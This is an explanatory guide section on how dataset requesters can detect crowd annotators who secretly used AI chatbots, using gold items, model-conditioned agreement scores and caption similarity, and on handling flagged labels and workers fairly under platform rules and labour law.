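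## Checking delivered labels for AI use

A requester who has only a finished file of items and labels, with no recordings or logs, can still detect AI use by comparing the labels with models' answers, with each other and with a new sample made under observation. Most of these checks examine one annotator at a time, so a requester who buys from a data company should ask for a file that identifies who made each label, by name or code. Researchers have tested the scoring and wording checks below only on text. The evidence from images is mainly about where people and models make different mistakes.

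### Comparing the labels with models' answers

The requester should first run several VLMs on the same items, giving each model what an annotator would probably give it, usually a screenshot and the question. Each run should be repeated at least three times because some answers change between runs. If the annotators did the work six months ago, the requester should include models that were popular then, since newer ones may no longer make the same mistakes.

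High agreement with a model is weak evidence that an annotator used it when the items are easy. Suppose an annotator and a model each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. They will give the same answer to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the questions even if the annotator has never used the model. An annotator who is right 99% of the time will agree with it on 94.1%, so a requester who flags the people with the highest agreement could accuse the most accurate ones.

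Repeating a model's mistakes is much stronger evidence of AI use. Suppose trusted people have identified 20 items that the model gets wrong. An honest annotator who errs on 5% of such items will repeat about one of the model's mistakes, while someone copying from a similar chatbot might repeat 16. The chance that the honest annotator repeats five or more is only about 0.3%. But if the images mislead people too, and honest annotators err on 20% of them, that chance rises to 37%. The comparison therefore works only on items that people find easy.

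The requester doesn't need to know which chatbot an annotator used, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test with multiple-choice text questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The figure for images could be quite different. People may also often choose the same wrong option as models, so the requester needs to know how often people choose it without AI help.

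Models make some visual mistakes just as consistently. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed four leading models a picture with the invented word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. Each model read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. In another picture, a fox was looking to the left, but the models answered all 12 times that it was looking at the viewer. An annotator who made both mistakes would be worth checking further.

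Other mistakes vary too much to reveal AI use. When the researchers asked the same models to count the rings of a certain colour, the correct answer was 106 and the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts. An annotator who copied a chatbot's count would probably submit a wrong number that didn't match any the requester had obtained from a chatbot.

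The requester can compare the coordinates of boxes and outlines from different workers. Two people rarely draw the same box to the pixel, so exact matches on many items suggest a common source. That source may be an AI model, or something legitimate such as a labelling tool that snaps boxes to the edges of objects.

Comparing delivered labels with a model's labels is also uninformative if the requester showed annotators that model's suggestions. The suggestions pull honest annotators' labels towards the model's, as they did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*.

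### Making gold items that models get wrong

A gold item is a task with a known answer, which requesters normally mix in with other tasks to test annotators. After the labels are delivered, a requester can still create gold items by having trusted people establish the correct answers for some of the labelled items. The useful ones are those that people reliably get right and models reliably get wrong.

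*HumanSightBench* offers a good method for choosing questions that people can answer but models can't answer easily. Su and colleagues kept a question only if it was clearly worded, had a single correct answer, and required no information beyond the image. Three people also had to answer it correctly on their own, and models had to fail when given only the text. The researchers then removed questions that models answered easily, which left 2,876.

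Even after this screening, GPT-6 Astra, a strong chatbot, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed every attempt at 461 questions (16%), including 62% of the counting questions. A requester should look for items like these, preferably ones on which the models also give the same wrong answer.

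A set of gold items should also include some that both people and models find easy. An annotator who gets these right but repeats the models' mistakes on the others has probably used a model. An annotator who does badly on both kinds is more likely to be careless.

A method from educational testing can help find items that humans and chatbots answer differently. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots two exams that included figures and images, 20 times each. For every question, they compared chatbots with people who had similar scores on the rest of the exam. On one chemistry question, 92% of students and 48% of the chatbots' attempts were correct, while on another the percentages were 43% and 92%, differences that would not be visible in a total score.

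The researchers also ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots' answers with those of randomly chosen people 50 times and counted how often the method still flagged a question. Requesters can similarly run their checks on annotators they trust and count the false alarms.

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) apply similar reasoning to test-takers. They look for patterns of right and wrong answers that would be unusual for a person of the test-taker's ability. An annotator who reads difficult charts perfectly but can't count six chairs would show such a pattern.

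### How gold items go out of date

A gold item no longer detects AI use once chatbots can answer it. In September 2026, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models' scores with published human scores on a wide range of visual tests.

| Skill | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 |
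| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Understanding video | 82.6 | 75.6 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Telling similar things apart | 96.5 | 86.1 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 |

Ordinary questions about printed text, charts or two-dimensional layouts are now poor gold items. Counting and recognition questions are more promising, but a model that scores 83% on counting still gets most of the counting questions right, so the requester has to test each item.

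Some items that distinguish people from AI models stop doing so within weeks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 14 models in June 2026, and none beat people in their twenties and thirties at telling real portraits from AI-made ones. The researchers added five new models about four weeks later, and when the paper came out in August, it reported that models had overtaken this age group.

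Progress is also uneven among puzzles that look similar. In *VRIQ* (2026), leading models scored 55–85% on abstract puzzles about rotated figures, while weaker models averaged 26%. On puzzles about visualising objects in three dimensions, the leading models averaged only 35%.

For future batches, a requester can generate new gold items automatically. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that draw random shapes, paths and tangled loops with known answers. An image generator then turns each drawing into a realistic picture, such as ropes on driftwood. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 of these questions, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. AI agents that could write and run image-analysis code scored 25–51%, so the items are less likely to catch a technically skilled annotator. The items may also look out of place among ordinary photographs.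 A trusted person should check that the image generator hasn't changed the answer.

The requester should save the models' answers to gold items on the day the annotators do the work, because later models may solve items that earlier ones failed. A model's correct answer in December is weak evidence of what an annotator's chatbot would have answered in June.

### Scoring agreement that a model can't explain

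Gold items require trusted people to establish the correct answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without known answers. It scores annotators by how much they agree with each other beyond what a model's labels already predict. Two honest annotators should agree even where the model is wrong, because both can see the right answer, whereas two people who copy the model have only its answers in common.

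The requester first has a reference model label the items and groups the items by its answer. For yes-or-no questions, there is one group where the model answered "yes" and another where it answered "no". If Z is the model's answer, the score for annotator i is

score = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(i and a peer agree on the same item | Z = k) − P(i and a peer agree on two random items | Z = k)].

The computation has four steps:

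1. Pick an item that the annotator labelled, and a random peer who labelled it too. Add one point if their labels agree.
2. Pick a random item from the same group that the peer labelled. Subtract one point if the peer's label for it matches the annotator's label for the first item.
3. Repeat this for all the annotator's items in the group and take the average.
4. Weight each group's average by its share of all items, then add the results.

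The subtraction keeps annotators from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. If 95% of the photographs show no damage, two annotators who always answer "no damage" agree on every photograph. But their answers also match when they come from two different photographs picked at random, so the annotators score zero.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no image questions, half with the answer "yes", and the reference model is wrong on 10 of each half. Grouping the questions by the model's answer gives two groups of 50, and the model is right on 40 in each. Two annotators who answer every question correctly always agree on the same question. If each annotator's answer is instead taken from an independently chosen question in the same group, the two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. For two annotators who copy the model, the answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons,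 because the model gives the same answer to every question in a group.

| Pair of annotators | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on random questions in the group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the true answer in the model's 20 errors | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Both repeat the model's 20 errors | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Ordinary inter-annotator agreement is perfect for both pairs, so it can't distinguish them. An honest annotator paired with a copier also scores zero, because the copier's answers contain nothing beyond the model's. Honest annotators' average scores therefore fall as more of their peers copy.

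The method works in this example only because the model gets 20 of the 100 questions wrong. If it got only two wrong, the honest pair's score would drop to about 0.04, which random variation could easily hide in a real set. The method is therefore of little use on tasks where the reference model makes almost no errors.

For questions with more than two options, two labels can count as agreeing without being identical. Zhang and colleagues calculate, for each pair of labels h and l,

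Δ(h, l, k) = P(h and l on the same item | Z = k) − P(h | Z = k) × P(l | Z = k).

A pair of labels counts as an agreement if Δ is positive, meaning the two labels occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, on a five-point preference scale, "slightly better" and "clearly better" might count as agreeing.

### What the scoring method assumes

The method needs honest annotators to have more in common than copiers do, once the requester has accounted for the reference model's labels. Zhang and colleagues measure what two sets of labels, A and B, have in common with

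I(A; B | Z) = Σ_z P(z) × Σ_{a,b} |P(a, b | z) − P(a | z) × P(b | z)|.

For yes-or-no questions, this is twice the score above. If X₁ and X₂ are two people's honest labels, and Z₁ and Z₂ are labels that two annotators get from chatbots, the condition is

I(X₁; X₂ | Z) > max[I(Z₁; Z₂ | Z), I(Z₁; X₂ | Z)].

When this condition holds and the requester knows which pairs of labels count as agreement, honest work gets a higher expected score than copying or guessing on some or all items. The mathematical model also assumes that the items are similar in kind and that, given the true answer, an honest person's mistakes are unrelated to a chatbot's. Misleading photographs can break the last assumption, because people and chatbots may both misread them.

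The researchers checked the condition by having five language models answer each question three times. The condition held in almost every case when the reference labels came from the same model that the simulated cheaters used. The exception was GPT-4 on preference comparisons, where two sets of its answers had slightly more in common (0.256) than two people's answers did (0.225).

The method can be much weaker when the reference model differs from the chatbot that annotators copied. Suppose two annotators copy the same answers from a chatbot that matches the reference model on 90% of the questions in each group. The pair scores 0.18, almost as high as the 0.20 for two honest annotators who each make independent errors on 10% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest computing the score with several reference models and keeping each annotator's lowest score. Honest annotators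 should score reasonably well with every model, while copiers should score badly with at least one.

The guarantee doesn't cover an annotator who answers first and then combines that answer with a chatbot's. Ruling out such mixed strategies requires stronger assumptions, which did not hold in the researchers' tests. People who ask a chatbot to check their work may therefore go undetected.

### How well the scoring worked

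None of the tests used images. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers judging each comment. The other had 10,461 comparisons of two text answers, each with ratings from two ordinary annotators and two experts recruited through Prolific. The second dataset is closer to visual preference comparisons.

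Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheaters by replacing some workers' labels. Some cheaters copied a language model's label for every item, some guessed, and some mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater when the copied model was GPT-4. Random scores would give 0.50.

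| Task | Plain agreement | Same score without the model's labels | Dawid–Skene | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Dawid–Skene, a standard method from 1979, estimates each worker's error rates and the true answers together. Using the model's labels helped a lot on the preference comparisons but barely on the comments. It also made bad results rarer. Across simulations with different mixtures of cheaters, the method's 10th-percentile result on preference comparisons was 0.77 with the model's labels and 0.43 without them.

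When the simulated cheaters copied GPT-3.5 on preference comparisons, Dawid–Skene outperformed the full method, scoring 0.96 to its 0.91. Older methods like Dawid–Skene work well when there are few copiers or each uses a different model, because the copiers' answers then stand out from everyone else's.

Even a result of 0.85 leaves considerable overlap, with some original workers scoring below the average simulated copier. These workers may have had difficult items or may have cheated themselves. The simulated copiers used a model for every item, so real annotators who use one occasionally would be harder to find.

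Reference labels for half the items were usually enough to beat the version without model labels, and a fifth was sometimes enough. For images, a sensible trial would have some trusted people label a few hundred items by hand and others copy a chatbot, then check whether the scores separate the two groups. The researchers warn that if models greatly outperform people on a task, the method could reward annotators for agreeing on a human misconception.

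### Looking for shared wording in captions

Captions contain more evidence of AI use than clicks do. The clearest evidence is text a chatbot addressed to its user, such as an offer to help or a request for the missing picture. Leftover formatting symbols and identical opening phrases across many captions are weaker clues. Curly quotation marks and long dashes are weaker still, because phones and word processors insert them automatically.

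Comparing captions across annotators can also help detect AI use. If two annotators mention an umbrella that isn't in the photograph, and a model's caption mentions it too, they have probably used a model. Similar descriptions of a red sofa that is in the photograph are weaker evidence, because both annotators may have just described what they saw.

Software can measure how similar participants' answers are to AI-written ones in wording and meaning. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, had four OpenAI models write 20 answers to each open-ended survey question. They then scored each participant's answer by its similarity to the closest AI answer, with a maximum score of 1. The table shows the share of participants' answers that scored above each of three thresholds.

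| Threshold | Surveys from before ChatGPT | Surveys from after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Flags in the older surveys are almost certainly false positives. At a threshold of 0.7, the method flagged more of the old answers than the new ones, so that threshold is useless. At 0.9, it rarely flagged an old answer but probably missed most AI use in the later surveys. Captions may need an even higher threshold, since people describing the same photograph have to mention much the same things. A requester can set the threshold using captions that trusted people wrote for the same images.

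Very low similarity could also indicate AI use. One participant had submitted a chatbot's reply saying that it would be glad to help but didn't know the question.

Asking a model whether an AI wrote the text worked badly. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly flagged an average of 6% of answers written before ChatGPT was released, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40%. Newer detectors may do better, but a requester should first test any detector on captions known to be written by people. A classifier trained on the task's own captions, like the one Veselovsky and colleagues built for summaries, is better than a general detector.

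All these methods fail on short captions. Average answer length in the seven surveys ranged from 14 to 33 words, while typed captions in COCO average 11. A person or a chatbot could easily write "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa." Annotators can also disguise a chatbot's caption by asking it for plain language and adding a spelling mistake. Classifiers can wrongly flag people who wrote their own captions and used AI only to correct the grammar. If the requester had a language model tidy up spoken captions, the checks should use the raw transcripts.

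Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to look past the wording. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each caption, such as whether it mentions the background, and the answers become a list of numbers, φ. The requester does the same for a model-written caption and removes the part of φ that points in the same direction:

φ′ = φ − (φ · u)u,

where u is the model caption's list, scaled to length 1. Annotators then score well if what remains of their captions resembles what remains of other people's. The researchers mention image descriptions as a possible use but tested the idea only on reviews of 500 scientific papers, where it worked better than comparing the full lists. It has no mathematical guarantee.

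### Working out how many flags are right

Suppose a requester checks 1,000 annotators, of whom 8% used AI. The check catches 80% of the AI users and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 80 | 64 |
| Worked honestly | 920 | 46 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 |

Only 64 of the 110 flagged annotators, or 58%, used AI. If 1% of the annotators had used it, the same check would flag about 58 people, of whom eight would have used AI. When AI use is rare, a check that sounds accurate can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags.

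The requester can still estimate the true rate. If f is the share of annotators flagged, s the share of AI users that the check catches, and q the false positive rate, then

true rate = (f − q) / (s − q) = (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.08.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives the rate for the whole group but doesn't show which flags are right. To estimate the share of labels instead of people, the requester can weight each annotator by the number of labels they delivered. This assumes the check works equally well on people who deliver many labels and those who deliver few.

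The estimate of AI use depends heavily on the check's false positive rate. If the check flags five of 100 trusted annotators, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the estimate of AI use between about 12% and zero. To estimate s, the rate at which the check catches AI use, the requester can have some people do the task with popular chatbots. This may make the check look better than it is, because workers hiding their AI use will take more care.

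Requiring two checks to agree can greatly reduce false accusations. If two checks each had the error rates above and their errors were independent, both would flag about 51 AI users and two honest annotators. But real checks often make mistakes about the same people. An annotator with unusually difficult images might look suspicious both on gold items and in Zhang and colleagues' score. A behavioural log, if one exists, is more useful as a second check because it doesn't depend on the labels.

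### Re-labelling a sample under observation

The most reliable check is to have trusted people relabel a random sample while someone watches. They should work without phones or chatbots and without seeing the delivered labels. A sample made up only of suspicious items would exaggerate the problem.

A small sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If 10% of the labels in a random sample of 300 are wrong, the rate for the whole set is probably between about 7% and 13%. If two people each check all 300 items at 30 seconds per item, the work takes five hours in total and costs $75 at $15 an hour. A supervisor who earns the same and watches five people at once adds $15. For comparisons that take eight minutes each, the total rises to $1,440.

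A larger sample can also show how many labels came from a model. Suppose three people label 2,500 items under observation. The first two settle the correct answer, and the third shows how often people make the model's mistakes without help. The reference model is wrong on 500 of the items. On those 500, the third person repeats its mistake 5% of the time and the delivered labels repeat it 14% of the time. If people who copy a chatbot would repeat it 80% of the time, the share of copied labels is

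(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%.

The delivered labels alone give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the total margin is somewhat wider because the other two rates are also estimates. At 30 seconds per item, this audit costs about $1,125 including supervision. Requesters can use it even if the data company refuses to say who made each label.

People also tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so honest annotators working at home may make more mistakes than the observed group. The 2,000 items that the model gets right help separate carelessness from copying. Careless annotators will also make more mistakes than the observed group on those items, while annotators who copy the model will make fewer.

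## Deciding what to do with suspect labels and the people who made them

A requester who suspects secret AI use has to decide whether to use the labels and whether to penalise the annotator. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* advises researchers to make these decisions separately. Participants still get paid if a researcher leaves their response out of the analysis. If the researcher rejects the response, the participant isn't paid and the rejection goes on their record. People with too many rejections lose access to the platform. Prolific therefore lets researchers exclude a response on suspicion alone, but not reject it.

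Keeping decisions about labels and pay separate need not cost much. In the last section's example, a check flagged 110 of 1,000 annotators, 46 of whom had done the work themselves. If each annotator made 100 labels at 12.5 cents each (30 seconds' work at $15 an hour), the original budget would be $12,500. Paying all 110 and buying replacement labels from other people would add $1,375, or 11%. Refusing to pay the 110 would save that money, but it would withhold $575 from the 46 who did the work.

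### What researchers have done

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, by Velutharambath and colleagues, reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. The survey covered free-text tasks, so the results may not apply to image tasks. Of the 100 respondents who had run free-text tasks, 44 had seen what they believed was AI use. The table shows what those 44 did, and they could give more than one answer.

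| Action | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Excluded the data | 56.8% |
| Kept the data with a label marking it as possibly AI-written | 27.3% |
| Set the data aside for separate analysis | 25.0% |
| Kept the data without special treatment | 13.6% |
| Rejected submissions | 38.6% |
| Blocked the workers | 38.6% |
| Withheld payment | 15.9% |
| Took no action against workers | 29.5% |

Some of the penalties probably rested on weak evidence. The researchers' most common reasons for suspicion were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each cited by 63.6%. Only nine of the 44 had workers who told them unprompted that they had used AI.

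### Choosing what to do with the labels

Dropping suspect labels is the most common response, but it may not make a majority vote more accurate. In the earlier example, five annotators each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and some of them copy a model that also gets 20% wrong. Suppose the requester knows exactly who copied. The table shows how often the final label is wrong if a coin toss settles ties.

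| What the requester does | Two of five copied | Three of five copied |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every label | 10.4% | 20% |
| Drops the copied labels | 10.4% | 20% |
| Counts all the copied labels together as one vote | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Replaces the copied labels with honest ones | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Dropping three copiers leaves two honest annotators, who disagree on 32% of the questions. Giving the three copiers one vote between them works better because the model's answer is still a useful independent opinion. Dropping copiers helps more when the model is worse than people at the task. If the model were wrong on half the questions, dropping two copiers would cut the error rate from 24.8% to 10.4%.

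In practice, the requester only knows that some annotators are more suspect than others, and can give the more suspect annotators' labels less weight. The requester could set the weights using the score that Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed, but should first check on a relabelled sample that weighted votes are more accurate than unweighted ones.

Collecting the labels again is the best fix for a benchmark or a human baseline, where independence from AI models matters most. The new job needs the safeguards that the original one lacked, or some of the replacements will also come from a model.

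Flagging keeps every label and adds a column that marks the suspect ones. It takes almost no work, and the requester can reverse the decision if a better check becomes available. But people who later merge the dataset with others may lose the column.

Sometimes a requester can estimate how many labels came from a model but not which ones, for example because the data company won't identify the annotators. Describing the whole set as AI-assisted is then more honest. The set may still be good enough to train a captioning model, but it can't serve as a human baseline.

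### How dropping labels can bias a dataset

Annotators are likely to seek help with difficult images, so dropping suspect work can make a dataset easier. Suppose a benchmark has one label for each of 800 easy and 200 difficult images. The requester drops 5% of the labels on easy images and 30% of those on difficult ones, which leaves 760 easy and 140 difficult images. A model that is right on 95% of easy images and 60% of difficult ones scores 88% on the full set and 89.6% on the reduced set.

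The requester can correct for this by counting each remaining difficult photograph 1.43 times and each easy one 1.05 times, which restores the original balance. The correction works only if the remaining difficult photographs resemble the missing ones. If annotators used AI for all the crowded street scenes, none of those scenes remain to be weighted.

Dropping everything by one prolific annotator may also change what models learn from a dataset. In *Image Retrieval from Contextual Descriptions* (2022), models did slightly better on image descriptions by workers whose other descriptions were in the training data than on descriptions by new workers. The models apparently learned some of the habits of individual writers.

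Before dropping any labels, the requester should compare the suspect and remaining labels by annotator, language and type of image. Prolific also advises setting the exclusion rule before collecting data and analysing the results with and without the suspect responses. Someone who chooses the rule afterwards may, even without meaning to, pick the one that makes a favoured model look best.

### When evidence is strong enough to withhold pay

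According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, researchers may reject work for reasons such as clear low effort, failed attention checks or a failed authenticity check, but not for accuracy below a threshold. An annotator who repeats a chatbot's mistakes on gold items would therefore normally still get paid, unless Prolific's support team agreed to an exception.

Fast work is a valid reason to reject a submission only if the total time is at least three standard deviations below the average. If a batch takes 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the cutoff is zero minutes, so nobody can be rejected for speed. Time spent on a single page never counts, so a suspiciously quick answer to one difficult chart isn't enough.

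Prolific recommends rejecting a response with its lowest authenticity rating after a brief manual review. The company tells participants that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions. The manual review matters because, at that rate, if 100 of 10,000 submissions contained AI help, Prolific would wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900.

Participants flagged on Prolific get a warning, and repeated flags can lead to a temporary restriction that the support team can't shorten. Participants can dispute a rejection, first with the researcher and then through Prolific. A person must review the case before Prolific puts an account on hold over these flags.

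Northeastern University's *Guidance* (2026) treats wrongly withholding pay as an ethical harm. It advises researchers to state in the consent form what will disqualify someone from payment, and warns that researchers who don't may have to pay everyone. The instructions for an annotation job should therefore state both the rules on AI and the penalty for breaking them.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

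Contractors can lose an ongoing source of income if a reviewer suspects them of using AI. In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that data companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI. The projects involved chatbots, and the reporting isn't specifically about image annotation. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

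The internal rules that Cox obtained ban AI and also forbid reviewers to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They also must not tell the people they review why they suspect AI, since this would make AI use easier to hide.

It is sensible to avoid unreliable detectors and look for several clues, but a reviewer's overall impression can still be wrong. One contractor described colleagues posting examples in Slack channels and asking whether they were AI, and said the answer was usually yes. Reviewers can't learn how often they are wrong unless someone later finds out who actually used AI.

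Mercor said it immediately removes people once it confirms they used AI to complete a task. The company did not explain in its statement what counts as confirmation.

### Secrecy and the right to answer

There is a good case for keeping some signals secret, because an annotator who learns that the page records pastes can retype a chatbot's caption, and one who learns which photographs are gold items can warn others. But an accused annotator who is told only that their work looked like AI can't respond to the specific evidence, even if they have a simple explanation, such as having drafted 12 captions in a word processor before pasting them in.

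The requester can usually show an annotator the evidence about their work without revealing the whole detection method. For example, it could tell the annotator which 12 captions arrived in a single paste and ask how they wrote them, while keeping its thresholds and other checks secret. This gives away one signal, which seems reasonable when the annotator could lose their income.

A short paid retest is a better option for gold items. If an annotator repeated the model's mistakes on 16 of 20 items at home but on only one of 20 similar items under observation, that would be strong evidence of AI use, though nervousness could affect the result. At 30 seconds per item, the retest would take ten minutes and cost about $5, with the annotator and a supervisor each paid $15 an hour.

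The law is starting to require platforms to explain penalties against workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, available on EUR-Lex, covers online work done in the EU through platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making, wherever the platform is based. If an automated system makes or supports a decision to refuse payment or close an account, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. These rules also protect most self-employed workers. However, the duty to give written reasons may not cover a dismissal based purely on a human reviewer's impression.

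Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

A global treaty, Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization, explicitly covers data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that the treaty entitles workers to request a written explanation of automated decisions such as non-payment or suspension, and a review that involves a person. The treaty was adopted only in June 2026, and governments still have to ratify it and write it into national law.

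### Who is most at risk of a false accusation

An annotator who writes a caption in Portuguese, translates it with software and pastes in the English version leaves much the same log as someone who pasted a chatbot's caption. Dictation software may insert a whole sentence without keystrokes. Accessibility tools can cause false flags too, so Prolific advises researchers to consider the participant's explanation.

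A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group. Suppose 20% of the honest annotators in the earlier example work in a second language, and the check wrongly flags 15% of them but only 2.5% of the others. The overall rate is still 5%, but second-language writers receive about 28 of the 46 false accusations. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for visual annotation, so requesters should include second-language writers and users of accessibility tools among the trusted people they test a check on.

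Dropping these annotators' work also harms the dataset. A requester who wants to know what people in different countries call the objects in a photograph could lose many of the answers that made the project worthwhile.

### Permitting AI use and recording it

Requesters could avoid some of these accusations by allowing certain kinds of help. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the most common reason people gave for using AI was that they wanted help expressing their thoughts. A requester who only needs to know what annotators saw loses little by letting them use translation or grammar tools.

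Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about when AI use is acceptable. Of the 120 who answered, 50.8% described situations in which some help would be fine, most often polishing language, and 11.7% said it was never acceptable. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers concrete examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and recording which tool workers used, what kind of help it gave and how much they relied on it.

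*Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* (2025) shows how much a requester can learn when the model's role is disclosed. A system based on GPT-4o proposed about 175,000 visual faults in 21,539 AI-generated images. Trained annotators then marked each one as accepted, rejected or unsure. Their review cut the average number of listed faults per image from 8 to 5.9, removing about a quarter of the model's suggestions.

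None of the annotators' three options let them add a fault that the model had missed. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues used an interface that avoids this problem by letting annotators describe or mark faults themselves.

Letting annotators use AI openly preserves a record of where the labels came from, and annotators don't have to hide a tool they find useful. The labels lose some independence from the model, but requesters can limit this by having annotators submit their own answer before they see the model's answer, which also shows how often they change their minds. Requesters still need checks, because some annotators may secretly consult another model before giving their first answer.

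It is safer to forbid AI help with the judgement itself when collecting human baselines or preferences meant to reflect people's own taste. Annotators can still have help wording an explanation.

### What a dataset's documentation should disclose

*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) usefully describes its planned use of AI. The researchers used ChatGPT to help draft guidelines, reword prompts and look for inconsistent annotations, while trained people made all the final judgements. Anyone using a dataset also needs to know how its makers checked for undeclared AI use by annotators, and what they did when they found it.

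Prolific recommends reporting how many responses the researchers flagged and excluded, what criteria they used, whether they set these in advance, and how the exclusions changed the results. The table adapts this advice to a visual dataset, using invented entries.

| What to disclose | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Annotators and dates | 1,000 people on an open platform labelled photographs between March and May 2026 |
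| Rules | Annotators could use translation tools, but could not send images or questions to a chatbot |
| Planned model assistance | None |
| Checks | 40 gold items and a log of window switches; the combined check wrongly flagged 5 of 100 trusted annotators |
| Findings | The check flagged 110 annotators; an estimated 8% used AI, with a plausible range of 0–12% |
| Treatment | The team paid everyone and replaced 11,000 labels, under a rule set before collection |
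| Effect on results | Model A led model B by 3.1 points with the original labels and by 2.6 with the replacements |

If the team found no suspect labels, it should still describe its checks in the documentation so that readers can judge what the checks might have missed. If nobody checked, the team should say so instead of calling the labels "human-verified".

The original labels are also worth releasing alongside the replacements, so that other researchers can apply their own exclusion rules. The files should identify annotators by new random codes rather than platform IDs, which could let future employers recognize someone who was wrongly flagged.
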